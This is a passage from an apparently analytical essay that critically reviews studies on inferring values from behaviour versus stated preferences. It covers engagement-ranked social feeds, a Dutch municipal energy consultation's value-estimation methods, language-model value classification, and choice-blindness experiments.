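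Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's crew can use the time an echo takes to return to work out how far away an object is, but only if they know how fast sound travels through the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. More echoes can't replace that knowledge. Similarly, more clicks help to predict clicks, but inferring preferences from them requires a theory of why people click, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

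Behaviour can diverge from preferences because people act automatically, not only because they are tempted. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss an audit of Facebook that shows this effect. Facebook's algorithm for ranking friends' posts placed posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the auditors allowed for how interesting the user found the content. In a survey, users valued these posts about as much as posts by friends of their own race or religion. The auditors did not find the same pattern in the algorithm that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The audit is informative because it compares quick choices with slower ones, which a single record of clicks doesn't allow.

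### The Twitter audit

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in the United States, recruited in February 2023, about the tweets an algorithm had picked for them. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Participants read the two sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

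Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's set would be rated higher than one from the chronological set about 52 times in 100, and a random political tweet would be rated lower than its chronological counterpart about 55 times in 100. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (by 0.24).

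People's behaviour favours the algorithm more clearly. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's internal tests, in which users spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one also raised engagement.

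Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from that person's pool of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones the algorithm chose. But nearly all of the drop came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. The pool was small, and the algorithm had selected half of it for engagement, so readers had few chances to pick a civil tweet from an opponent.

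The audit judged Twitter's ranking by users' own verdicts on single tweets, but it did not record which of those tweets each participant would have clicked. So it shows that the ranking departed from what users said they wanted, but not that the users were weak-willed. The algorithm may have predicted some people's behaviour badly. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

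### A study of young adults' news feeds

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) measured both kinds of preference in the same group of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The study measured revealed preference by how many times they engaged with each post. To state their preferences, participants then divided ten coins among eight different posts from the same categories, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

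Kim and colleagues counted a person as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed, such as a conspiracy theory or a post from an unreliable outlet, but gave that category one coin or none. This test is loose because ten coins spread over eight posts average only 1.25 each. Someone with no strong views who spread the coins evenly would give most posts one coin, and would be counted as having a gap after engaging with almost any low-quality post.

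Of the 48 people who started the survey, seven did not consent or failed an attention check, and three did not use social media for news. The researchers excluded four more who had no gap, because they wanted to study how people understand the gap. Six declined the interview, seven did not show up for it, and the researchers dropped one interview for poor data, which left 20 people. Such a sample cannot show how common gaps are. As a group, these participants gave more coins to high-quality sources without engaging with them more, but this is unsurprising because the researchers had selected them for roughly that pattern.

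In hour-long interviews, the 20 participants acted as designers of a recommendation system. Each chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative), described the values that should guide that user's feed, and then ranked or discarded 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared the resulting feeds with an engagement-maximising feed, which ordered the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook.

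Kim and colleagues compared the feeds using rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two rankings are and gives most weight to the top places. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did ($t = -2.819$, $p = 0.01$), by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's $d = -0.669$). The participants had therefore pushed down the posts that drew the most engagement. Politics may account for some of this, because the engagement-maximising feed leaned right while the participants, only four of whom were Republicans, made feeds that leaned left. Kim and colleagues plot the overlap scores but do not state the averages.

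Most participants explained their rankings in terms of balance and accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. One called the engagement-maximising feed a "war zone". Another recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting a flood of them. They mostly blamed the platforms, saying that controversy attracts clicks, that clicks bring in money and that the most opinionated users click the most. That may well explain the engagement-maximising feed, but not why participants had engaged with low-quality posts in the survey, where the researchers, not an algorithm, had picked the eight posts.

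Four of the 20 produced feeds much like the engagement-maximising one. Two did so deliberately, reasoning as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. Their rankings would be a misleading record of what they valued.

The interview compares what a participant thinks an invented person should ideally see with what strangers clicked in the past. Kim and colleagues used invented users so that participants would feel less pressure to look good, but they acknowledge that this may have made the answers less like how people think about their own feeds. The interview shows fairly well what these young adults think a news feed should contain, but only the coin task tests whether they act on what they say they want for themselves.

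### The case for trusting clicks

There are good reasons to trust what people do over what they say. People who watch a video give up time they could have spent on something else, whereas survey respondents give up nothing by describing a flattering version of themselves. Few people like telling a researcher that they enjoy gossip and quarrels. Someone who asks for long science articles but never opens one may be naming what she thinks a well-informed person would read, in which case a platform that followed her request would be holding her to an ideal she has never acted on.

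Even sincere people may also describe what they want badly. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built custom feeds for users of the social network Bluesky, who preferred feeds based on a guided interview to feeds based on descriptions they had written on their own. So when someone's clicks don't match her first description of what she wants, she may only have left things out.

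The argument from cost is weaker for clicks than for solar panels, because a click takes only a moment. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that even the time people spend on a video partly reflects its length. The Twitter audit also fits poorly with the idea that people only report a flattering version of themselves. If they did, they would probably say they didn't want hostile tweets in general, but they mainly said this about tweets aimed at their own side. A sceptic could answer that many people aren't embarrassed to dislike their opponents.

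The strongest case for inferring values from behaviour would count deliberate choices as well as quick reactions. Deliberate choices include buying small bags of Doritos and following or muting an account. Anyone who accepts these as evidence can agree with Kleinberg and colleagues that clicks mislead, without trusting surveys. People can still disagree about which choices should count when they conflict.

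### Feeds ranked by what users say

Two live tests at Meta, Facebook's parent company, suggest that people's survey answers are more than attempts to look good, because using the answers to rank a feed did not make people use it less. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the first test, in which the company asked random viewers of short videos how well a video matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules of thumb had picked out as interesting to a user, only 48.3 percent were interesting by the user's own account. Engineers trained a model on the answers, which raised that share to 63.2 percent, and added its predictions to the ranking. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

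The better ratings are weak evidence by themselves, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to much the same question. The rise in engagement is stronger evidence, since it means the answers contained information about behaviour that the earlier signals lacked. But the new feed still relied heavily on predicted engagement, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to a feed based on stated preferences alone.

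In the second test, *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding their answers to a model that predicted who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 percent. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests did not significantly improve accuracy. When the researchers used predicted answers to the question about returning to adjust a live feed for 14 days, visits per user rose by only 0.03 percent, while clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6 percent.

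Answers about whether something was "worth your time" could predict behaviour badly for two reasons. A defender of revealed preference could conclude that people answer with an idealised self in mind. Alternatively, people may answer honestly and still return often to things they consider a waste of time, like the owner of the smart pantry, who goes back to it every day. Bakhshi and colleagues scored the answers against behaviour, so their result is consistent with both explanations.

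Time spent and reported experience can also move in opposite directions. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives followed the researchers' goals, such as reducing political hostility, not the users' stated preferences. People given the alternative feeds spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X but reported slightly fewer positive experiences across the platforms in the study. An analyst with only the X usage logs would have counted the change as an improvement.

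Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let users adjust the ranking themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, they had a language model score posts on X for 19 values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. In one experiment, 250 people used sliders to say which values they wanted more or less of, and the system reordered posts from their own feeds. Participants then tried to recognise the reordered feed in an unlabelled pair and succeeded 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The test did not measure whether they liked the reordered feed.

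Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that the new order was almost unrelated to the original one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). They interpret this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. However, their method ignores the original order except to break ties, and even a random shuffle would score about 0. Their comparison with a standard values questionnaire is more relevant to estimating values. Among the 47 people who could move all the sliders, the settings correlated only moderately with questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). One possible reason is that someone may care a great deal about a value such as tradition without wanting to read about it.

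### Telling weak will from an idealised answer

A gap between the outlets people follow and the ones they say they want can also arise because changing the list takes effort, rather than from weak will or flattery. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) ran a large field experiment on Facebook in which a simple interface prompted users to choose actively which news outlets to follow. The interventions brought the outlets people followed closer to their stated preferences. If people had stated those preferences only to look good, they would have had little reason to act on them once it became easy. Some had probably followed outlets years earlier and never reviewed the list.

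Suppose a woman says she wants science news but mostly clicks on celebrity gossip. Competing explanations for this mismatch predict different behaviour if a platform lets her choose next week's feed privately and in advance, then asks her to choose again after using it.

| Explanation | Her choice in advance | Her choice after a week of science news |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Science | Science again, even if she often strayed to gossip |
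| Idealised answer | Gossip, since nobody is watching | Gossip |
| Inertia | Science | Science, and she rarely strays |
| Incomplete description | Science | Something else, such as science with more humour |

Her second choice matters more than her behaviour during the week. If she drifts back to gossip by Tuesday, she may have given in to temptation or may have found that science news bores her. If she asks for science again on Sunday, knowing how the week went, temptation is the more likely explanation. She might still be keeping up an ideal for her own benefit, even in private, but after several such weeks she would be giving up her own time to do it.

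Another check is to vary how long she has to choose. If she picks gossip when hurried and science when given a minute to think, she probably picks gossip automatically, as the Facebook users seem to have done. If she picks gossip at either speed but tells an interviewer that she wants science, her answer is more doubtful evidence than her choices.

Both checks assume that a calm choice made in advance represents her better than a quick one. That is a normative assumption, which her behaviour can't establish. They also assume that her calm choices agree with one another. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that a user might feel liberal on some days and "other days something else". If the woman asks for science one Sunday, gossip the next and sport the week after, she may have no settled view about her feed.

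## A citizen survey on energy policy: estimating values from choices and written reasons

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held a consultation on energy policy that collected both residents' choices and their reasons. Earlier sustainable energy projects had met public resistance, and the municipality wanted residents to help shape the next policy. The organisers developed six options with 45 citizens, then asked residents to divide 100 points among the options. Residents could then write a reason, or "motivation", for each option they had given points to. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one motivation, for a total of 3,229.

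*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to compare five ways of estimating how each resident ranks a set of values. It also tests a rule for deciding which residents to question further. The five methods first appeared in a shorter paper from the same group, *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022).

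Before either paper, four annotators had read the motivations, marked words that expressed values and agreed on a list of 18. Liscio and colleagues kept five of these:

- cost-effectiveness (money well spent, no waste);
- nature and landscape;
- leadership (someone takes charge and provides clarity);
- cooperation;
- self-determination (residents make their own decisions about renewable energy).

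Liscio and colleagues kept the values that annotators had marked at least 250 times, except for "necessity", which they did not consider a well-formulated value. The five remaining values account for 2,098 of the annotators' 4,433 labels (47%). A resident who cared most about sharing the burdens fairly, a value left out because it had only 185 labels, still gets a ranking of these five. The researchers say they wanted to demonstrate their methods, not to describe the residents' values comprehensively.

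### From points to a ranking of values

Estimating values from points requires knowing which values each option serves. Liscio and colleagues record this in a value-option matrix, which has a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it is not. Every resident starts with the same matrix. A cell gets a 1 if at least 20 motivations for that option, across all residents, are labeled with that value. The number of such motivations is in brackets below.

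| Option | Average points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 1 (90) | 1 (50) | 1 (349) | 1 (80) | 1 (35) |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | 1 (85) | 1 (29) | 1 (40) | 1 (131) | 1 (305) |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | 1 (102) | 0 (11) | 1 (42) | 1 (35) | 0 (7) |
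| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 1 (85) | 1 (269) | 0 (13) | 0 (17) | 0 (8) |
| 5. Focus on storing energy | 12.96 | 1 (89) | 1 (27) | 0 (11) | 0 (13) | 1 (20) |
| 6. Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | 1 (58) | 1 (47) | 0 (3) | 1 (31) | 0 (16) |

The choices-only method gives each value the points of every option to which it is relevant. If $c_o$ is the number of points a resident gives to option $o$, and $VO(v,o)$ is the matrix entry for value $v$ and option $o$, the score of the value is

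$$U(v)=\sum_{o} VO(v,o)\,c_o$$

In the paper's example, a resident divides her 100 points among the six options as (10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20). Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six, so it scores 100. Nature and landscape gets all the points except the 30 for option 3, so it scores 70. Leadership gets 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, cooperation gets 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80, and self-determination gets 10 + 20 + 0 = 30. Her estimated ranking is therefore cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership, self-determination.

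But cost-effectiveness would have come first, or tied for first, however she had divided her points, because it always scores the total and no value can score more. Nature, for example, ties with it for anyone who gives nothing to option 3. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the choices-only method produces this ranking for every resident. A resident who would pay double to keep wind turbines off the horizon gets the same top value as one who only wants a cheap supply.

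All five values are marked as relevant in the rows for options 1 and 2, so points given to either option raise every score equally and don't affect the ranking. On average, these two options received just over half of the points. Someone who gives all 100 points to "the municipality takes the lead" ends up with a five-way tie. Annotators found leadership in 349 motivations for that option and self-determination in only 35, but both values get a 1 because both counts are above the threshold of 20.

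The remaining points therefore decide the order. Applying the matrix to the average points in the table gives about 93 for cost-effectiveness (the published averages don't quite add up to 100), 83 for nature, 65 for cooperation, 64 for self-determination and 60 for leadership. This order matches the average ranking Liscio and colleagues report for the choices-only method. Leadership comes last, even though the most popular option was for the municipality to lead.

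A different matrix could reduce these distortions. Liscio and colleagues suggest starting from residents' own reports of their values, an earlier consultation, policymakers' estimates or the estimates for a demographic group. They also suggest replacing the ones and zeros with finer-grained numbers. For instance, the entry for leadership under option 1 could be 0.58 to represent leadership's share of the labels for that option. But using any matrix built from other people's motivations means assuming that a resident chose an option for the reasons that others gave.

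### Four ways to use the written reasons

The other four methods use what each resident wrote. Liscio and colleagues base them on Scheffler's idea that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. They argue that if a resident's values shaped her choice, those values should appear in her written reasons.

The motivations-only method does not use the points. It counts how many of a resident's motivations mention each of the five values and ranks the values by that count. A mention therefore counts the same whether the option it supports received 5 points or 60. Many values tie because the average resident wrote fewer than four motivations, and the annotators found only about two value mentions for every three motivations.

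The tie-break method starts from the choices-only ranking and uses the motivations only where two values have the same score. A resident who divides her points as (30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0) gets 80 for both leadership and cooperation. If her motivations mention cooperation but not leadership, the method ranks cooperation higher.

The third method lets motivations override choices by editing the resident's own copy of the matrix. When she mentions a value to explain her choice of an option, the method sets that option's entries to 0 for any unmentioned values that currently rank above the mentioned one, on the assumption that they are irrelevant to that choice. It then recalculates the scores.

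The resident with points (10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20) might write only one motivation, for option 3, saying that companies may build the plants as long as the municipality stays in charge. The annotators would label this as leadership. Cost-effectiveness, cooperation and nature all rank above leadership, so the method would set their entries for option 3 to 0, though nature's entry was already 0.

| | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
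|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for option 3, before | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Entry for option 3, after | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score before | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Score after | 70 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose the 30 points she gave to option 3. Leadership rises from fourth place to third. Nature, which she never mentioned, rises from third to joint first because none of its points came from option 3.

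The override treats silence about a value as evidence, which goes further than Scheffler's idea. A resident may leave out cost because she doesn't care about it, or because she thinks it too obvious to mention. Most motivations mention at most two of the five values, so silence about any particular value is normal.

The fourth method reconciles motivations across options. In the paper's example, a resident gives leadership as her reason for option 1 and self-determination as her reason for option 2. The first reason suggests that leadership matters more to her than self-determination, and the second suggests the opposite. The method assumes that each value mattered only where she mentioned it, so it sets self-determination to 0 for option 1 and leadership to 0 for option 2. It therefore takes points only from values she mentions for at least one option.

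Liscio and colleagues also combine the last three methods by reconciling motivations across options, then applying the override, then breaking ties. If the resident with points (10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20) writes the two motivations just described, her scores change as follows.

| | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
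| After reconciling | 100 | 70 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| After the override | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The tie-break then puts leadership ahead of nature because she mentioned leadership. Her final ranking is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, leadership, nature, self-determination. The two values she mentioned, leadership and self-determination, come third and last, whereas the motivations-only method would have put them joint first. Different points could produce quite a different ranking, but the example shows that the combined method can keep much of the starting matrix's bias even when the resident's written reasons support other values.

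The combined method reduces the number of ones in the matrix from 21 to an average of 15.7 across all residents. Its average ranking still begins with cost-effectiveness and nature, which do not differ significantly, followed by self-determination, leadership and cooperation. The motivations-only method puts leadership first on average, so a council's conclusion about what its residents care about most would depend on the method it used.

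*How to build a campfire?* (2026) reports on a consultation about replacing natural gas for heating, in which 635 participants used the same format, Participatory Value Evaluation. Their written explanations relied heavily on personal ideals, such as freedom of choice or "togetherness", and these seemed to outweigh concerns about cost. They were different people answering different questions, so the result is only weak evidence about Súdwest-Fryslân. It does give some reason to doubt that cost comes first for everyone, which suggests that analysts should not start from that assumption.

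### The test against two evaluators

To compare the methods, Liscio and colleagues recruited two evaluators who knew about values and about this consultation, and did not describe the methods to them. The evaluators saw a resident's points and motivations and a pair of values, and judged which value ranked higher for that resident. They could also answer "equal" or "don't know". They judged up to four pairs per resident, drawn at random from the pairs that the methods ranked differently.

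The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons, and 766 were left after Liscio and colleagues removed the "I do not know" answers. So in more than a quarter of cases, an informed reader who had all of a resident's answers could not say which of two values the resident put first.

Both evaluators judged the same pair for the same resident in 269 cases. Although they had read the same points and sentences, they agreed in only 122 cases (45 percent). This agreement was better than chance, with a kappa of 0.247.

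Liscio and colleagues based their main result on the 122 agreed cases, where the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone. The motivations-only method and the override used by itself did almost as well as the combined method. The reconciling method did slightly worse than choices alone, perhaps because it subtracts points only from values the resident mentioned.

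The ratio partly reflects how poorly the choices-only method did. Even if the combined method matched all 122 cases, choices alone matched at most 46, or 38 percent. Picking one of the three answers at random would match about 41. The choices-only method ranked cost-effectiveness first or joint first for everyone, so it was easy to beat, and beating it does not show that choices are uninformative. A better matrix might have extracted more information from the same points.

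The ratio is also unstable. Siebert and colleagues had reported 3.31 from the same numbers of comparisons and agreements. Their matrix differed in one cell, which marked cooperation as relevant to option 4 even though that option had only 17 cooperation motivations, below the threshold of 20. This may or may not explain the change, but with so few cases, a handful of judgements can shift the ratio this much. If the combined method matched 90 of the 122, for example, ratios of 2.64 and 3.31 would mean that choices alone matched about 34 and 27, a difference of only seven judgements.

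The combined method's small advantage over using motivations alone deserves even less weight, because Liscio and colleagues tried two orders for combining the methods and kept the one that matched the evaluators better. They also call the advantage slight and say it needs confirming on other data.

### Agreement with observers

This test measures the methods against the opinions of two outside evaluators. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right. To judge what a resident cared about, the evaluators had only the points and motivations that the methods also used.

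Checking estimates against evaluators' judgments favours methods that rely on the written motivations. Suppose a resident writes that the municipality must take charge. An evaluator asked whether she values leadership above cost will probably say yes, because she mentioned leadership and not cost. The motivations-only method reaches the same answer by counting mentions. Their agreement shows that the method approximates a human reading of the text. But if she mentioned leadership because it sounded public-spirited, and cost decided her vote, then the evaluator and the method are both wrong, and their agreement still counts as a success for the method.

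Restricting the analysis to cases where the evaluators agreed makes this more likely. Liscio and colleagues did so to reduce the effect of individual biases, which is reasonable when two evaluators differ so much. But evaluators tend to agree when a resident has plainly named one value and left out the other. The 147 disputed cases probably include many residents whose words are ambiguous or conflict with their points, and a careful method would be most useful for these residents.

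The test shows that a method that uses the comments comes closer to readers' judgements of what each writer values than this choices-only method does. Such a method may save a lot of work for analysts who already intend to have people read and judge thousands of comments. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that using third-party judgements limits the validity of their results, and write that consulting the participants themselves would be the most effective remedy.

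In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, other researchers (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) used the rankings and matrices that the best-performing method had estimated for the 876 residents, treating them as the residents' value systems. Their algorithm sorted the residents into groups with similar values (eight groups in their preferred version) and derived a ranking of the six policy options for each group. They suggest that a government could use such groups to propose different policies in different areas, or to target electoral campaigns.

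Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their groups serve individuals much better than a single consensus does. They measure this by how close each group's values are to the estimates for its members. A resident whose estimate is wrong can therefore count as well served while her group supports a policy she dislikes. They contribute a grouping method, which would work equally well on estimates that residents had checked. Without that check, errors in the first study's estimates carry over into the second study, where they are harder to see.

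### Choosing which residents to ask

Liscio and colleagues want their software to ask residents questions during a consultation. They distinguish two reasons why a resident's points and motivations might conflict. The software may have misread her words, in which case she can correct it. Or the inconsistency may be real, in which case she could reflect on it and then change her points or add to her motivation.

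Questions take up residents' time, and extra effort may put people off taking part. Liscio and colleagues therefore propose a disambiguation strategy, a rule for deciding whom to ask first. It selects the residents whose choices-only ranking differs most from their motivations-only ranking. To measure the difference, they use the Kemeny distance:

$$d_K(R_C,R_M)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|x^{C}_{jk}-x^{M}_{jk}\right|$$

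Here $R_C$ is the ranking from choices, $R_M$ is the ranking from motivations, and $n$ is the number of values. For each ranking, $x_{jk}$ is 1 if value $j$ is above value $k$, −1 if it is below, and 0 if the two are tied. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put them in opposite orders, 1 if only one ranking has them tied, and 0 if the rankings agree. Five values form ten pairs, so the distance runs from 0 to 20.

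For the resident who wrote one motivation, about leadership, the distance between the two rankings is 12, and half of it comes from values she did not mention. Her choices rank cost-effectiveness, cooperation and nature above leadership, while her motivation ranks leadership above all three, which adds 6. Both rankings put leadership above self-determination, which adds nothing. The other six pairs are between values she did not mention, so they are ordered in the first ranking but tied in the second, which adds another 6.

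A resident whose motivations mention none of the five values has a distance of 10 if her choices produce no ties. The average distance in the data is 8.0, so she looks more inconsistent than average even though she hasn't contradicted herself. Liscio and colleagues found that the strategy tended to select residents who had written fewer motivations than average.

Liscio and colleagues tested the strategy in a simulation. RobBERT, a Dutch language model, learned to label the motivations, starting with those of 10 percent of the residents available for training. In each of five rounds, the strategy picked 39 more residents, and the model received the labels that annotators had already assigned to their motivations, so no resident answered any questions. The researchers compared this strategy with picking 39 residents at random and with picking the 145 motivations the model was least certain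 about.

All three approaches did about equally well. Under each, the model's labels improved rapidly and were close to their best after training on roughly 30 percent of the motivations. The estimated rankings improved at the same pace. With about 15 percent of the data, picking uncertain motivations gave slightly worse rankings than the other two, but Liscio and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

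They offer two explanations. The first is that the rankings depend mostly on how accurately the model labels the motivations, and in a small dataset no method of choosing examples improved the labels faster than any other. Earlier research on this kind of training had also found that no selection rule works best in every case and that some do no better than choosing at random. The second is that the distance between the two rankings may be a poor way to decide whom to ask. Large distances are common in this dataset, and distortions in the starting matrix probably produce some of them.

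The null result applies only to whether questioning the most conflicted residents trains the software faster for everyone else. The simulation did not measure how much the estimates of those residents' own values would improve if they could correct them, which might be the better reason to question them. A resident could also say things that no annotator knows, such as that cost mattered so much to her that she saw no need to mention it.

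For future work, Liscio and colleagues propose letting participants adjust their estimated ranking directly, not only the labels on their motivations. They also suggest other ways to choose whom to ask, such as starting with people whose rankings contain the most ties or whose points are most unusual.

### Later work and better labelling

Two later studies involving members of the group examine how much readers differ, though both again rely on annotators. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five computer science students labelled the values in 50 motivations from the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation, choosing from 54 general human values that the researchers then grouped into 20. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people, was 0.0144 for values, barely above chance. The students agreed much more on the topic of each motivation, with a kappa of 0.514.

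The original annotators had an easier task in one respect, because they developed their categories from the motivations and agreed on a common list. Still, the students' disagreement makes it doubtful that each motivation has one correct set of labels, and a classifier trained on one team's labels learns to reproduce that team's interpretations of the motivations.

Dobrinoiu and colleagues then used a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict each student's labels. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that are predicted. Without any information about the student, the model averaged 0.217. With ten examples of how the student had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of similar motivations, the average rose to about 0.35, and the best result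 for any one student was 0.444.

In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which arguments people will interpret differently, so that moderators could ask more questions about them. On a separate collection of arguments labelled by crowd workers, their best model reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for guessing. Models that first predicted each annotator's labels and then compared them mostly did worse than guessing. Predicting disagreement may be a better way to decide whom to question than Kemeny distance, because it identifies ambiguous wording rather than people who wrote little. They have not tested it in a live consultation.

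The energy study's classifier, RobBERT, is also dated. It reached an F1 of 0.64 on the five values when trained on all the available data. Early attempts to replace such models with general chatbots did not help much. Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Cavalcante Siebert (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments*, found that GPT-3.5-turbo performed almost as well as a specially trained model.

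Newer models seem considerably better. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of ten basic values each mainly expressed. The 20 models that gave usable answers were right 68 percent of the time on average. The best, Gemma-4-26B, reached 86 percent, although it is far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Two people labelling the same text independently chose the same value 62 percent of the time.

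These figures are not comparable with RobBERT's 0.64, because choosing one value out of ten is a different task from identifying any number of values out of five. The texts were also unusually clear, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only those on which two other language models had agreed, and then took the highest-scoring ones for each value. Residents' hurried comments about wind farms would probably be harder to classify. The 86 percent measures agreement with the label the two models had chosen, and both human annotators chose that label for only 61 percent of the texts.

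The models also mostly erred in particular directions. They mistook universalism (concern for all people and for nature) for benevolence (concern for those close to us) in 29.5 percent of cases, but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9 percent. Chetvergov and colleagues warn that such an error can misrepresent a demand for equal access as a call for charity. Random errors would partly cancel out over thousands of comments, but errors like these would push universalism down the whole town's ranking of values.

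Mislabelling had a modest effect on individual rankings in the energy study. Rankings based on RobBERT's labels differed from those based on the annotators' labels by an average Kemeny distance of 1.88 out of 20, about the same as reversing one pair of values. The distance would probably have been larger on new motivations, since RobBERT had trained on the ones it was labelling. Liscio and colleagues used the annotators' labels throughout the comparison with the two evaluators, so a perfect classifier would not have changed that result. It also would not have changed the starting matrix or shown whether the residents would have recognised their own rankings.

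## Experiments on whether people's stated reasons explain their choices

Some of the methods for the Dutch energy consultation use a resident's written motivation to correct what her points suggest about her values. This makes sense only if people's stated reasons are good evidence of why they chose as they did. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s. They set up choices whose real cause they can measure, or secretly change a person's recorded choice, and then ask the person to explain the choice.

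### Stockings, photographs and a moral survey

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality and explained why. The pairs were identical, yet people picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

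People's stated reasons are compared here with a pattern across the whole group. The pattern shows that position influenced some people's choices but not which people's, since some who picked the right-hand pair would have picked the same pair wherever it was placed. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose the situations for their studies largely because they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't measure how often people misjudge their own reasons in daily life. They add that this selection worked badly, because they were no better than the participants at predicting which influences would matter.

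In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most swaps went unnoticed, an effect called choice blindness. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and at most 26 percent including those they mentioned only afterwards.

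Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the swapped photograph, such as the woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Three raters who did not know which reasons followed a swap found those reasons as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

A reason that fits only the face that was swapped in can't have caused the choice. This doesn't show that people also invented their reasons for the other faces, though Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility as a "radical reading" of their results. But even a confident, detailed reason may be improvised, which is a problem for anyone who reads written motivations.

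Faces are a matter of taste, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a nine-point scale. About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues. A hidden paper slip then came away from the page, reversing the wording of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that large-scale state monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

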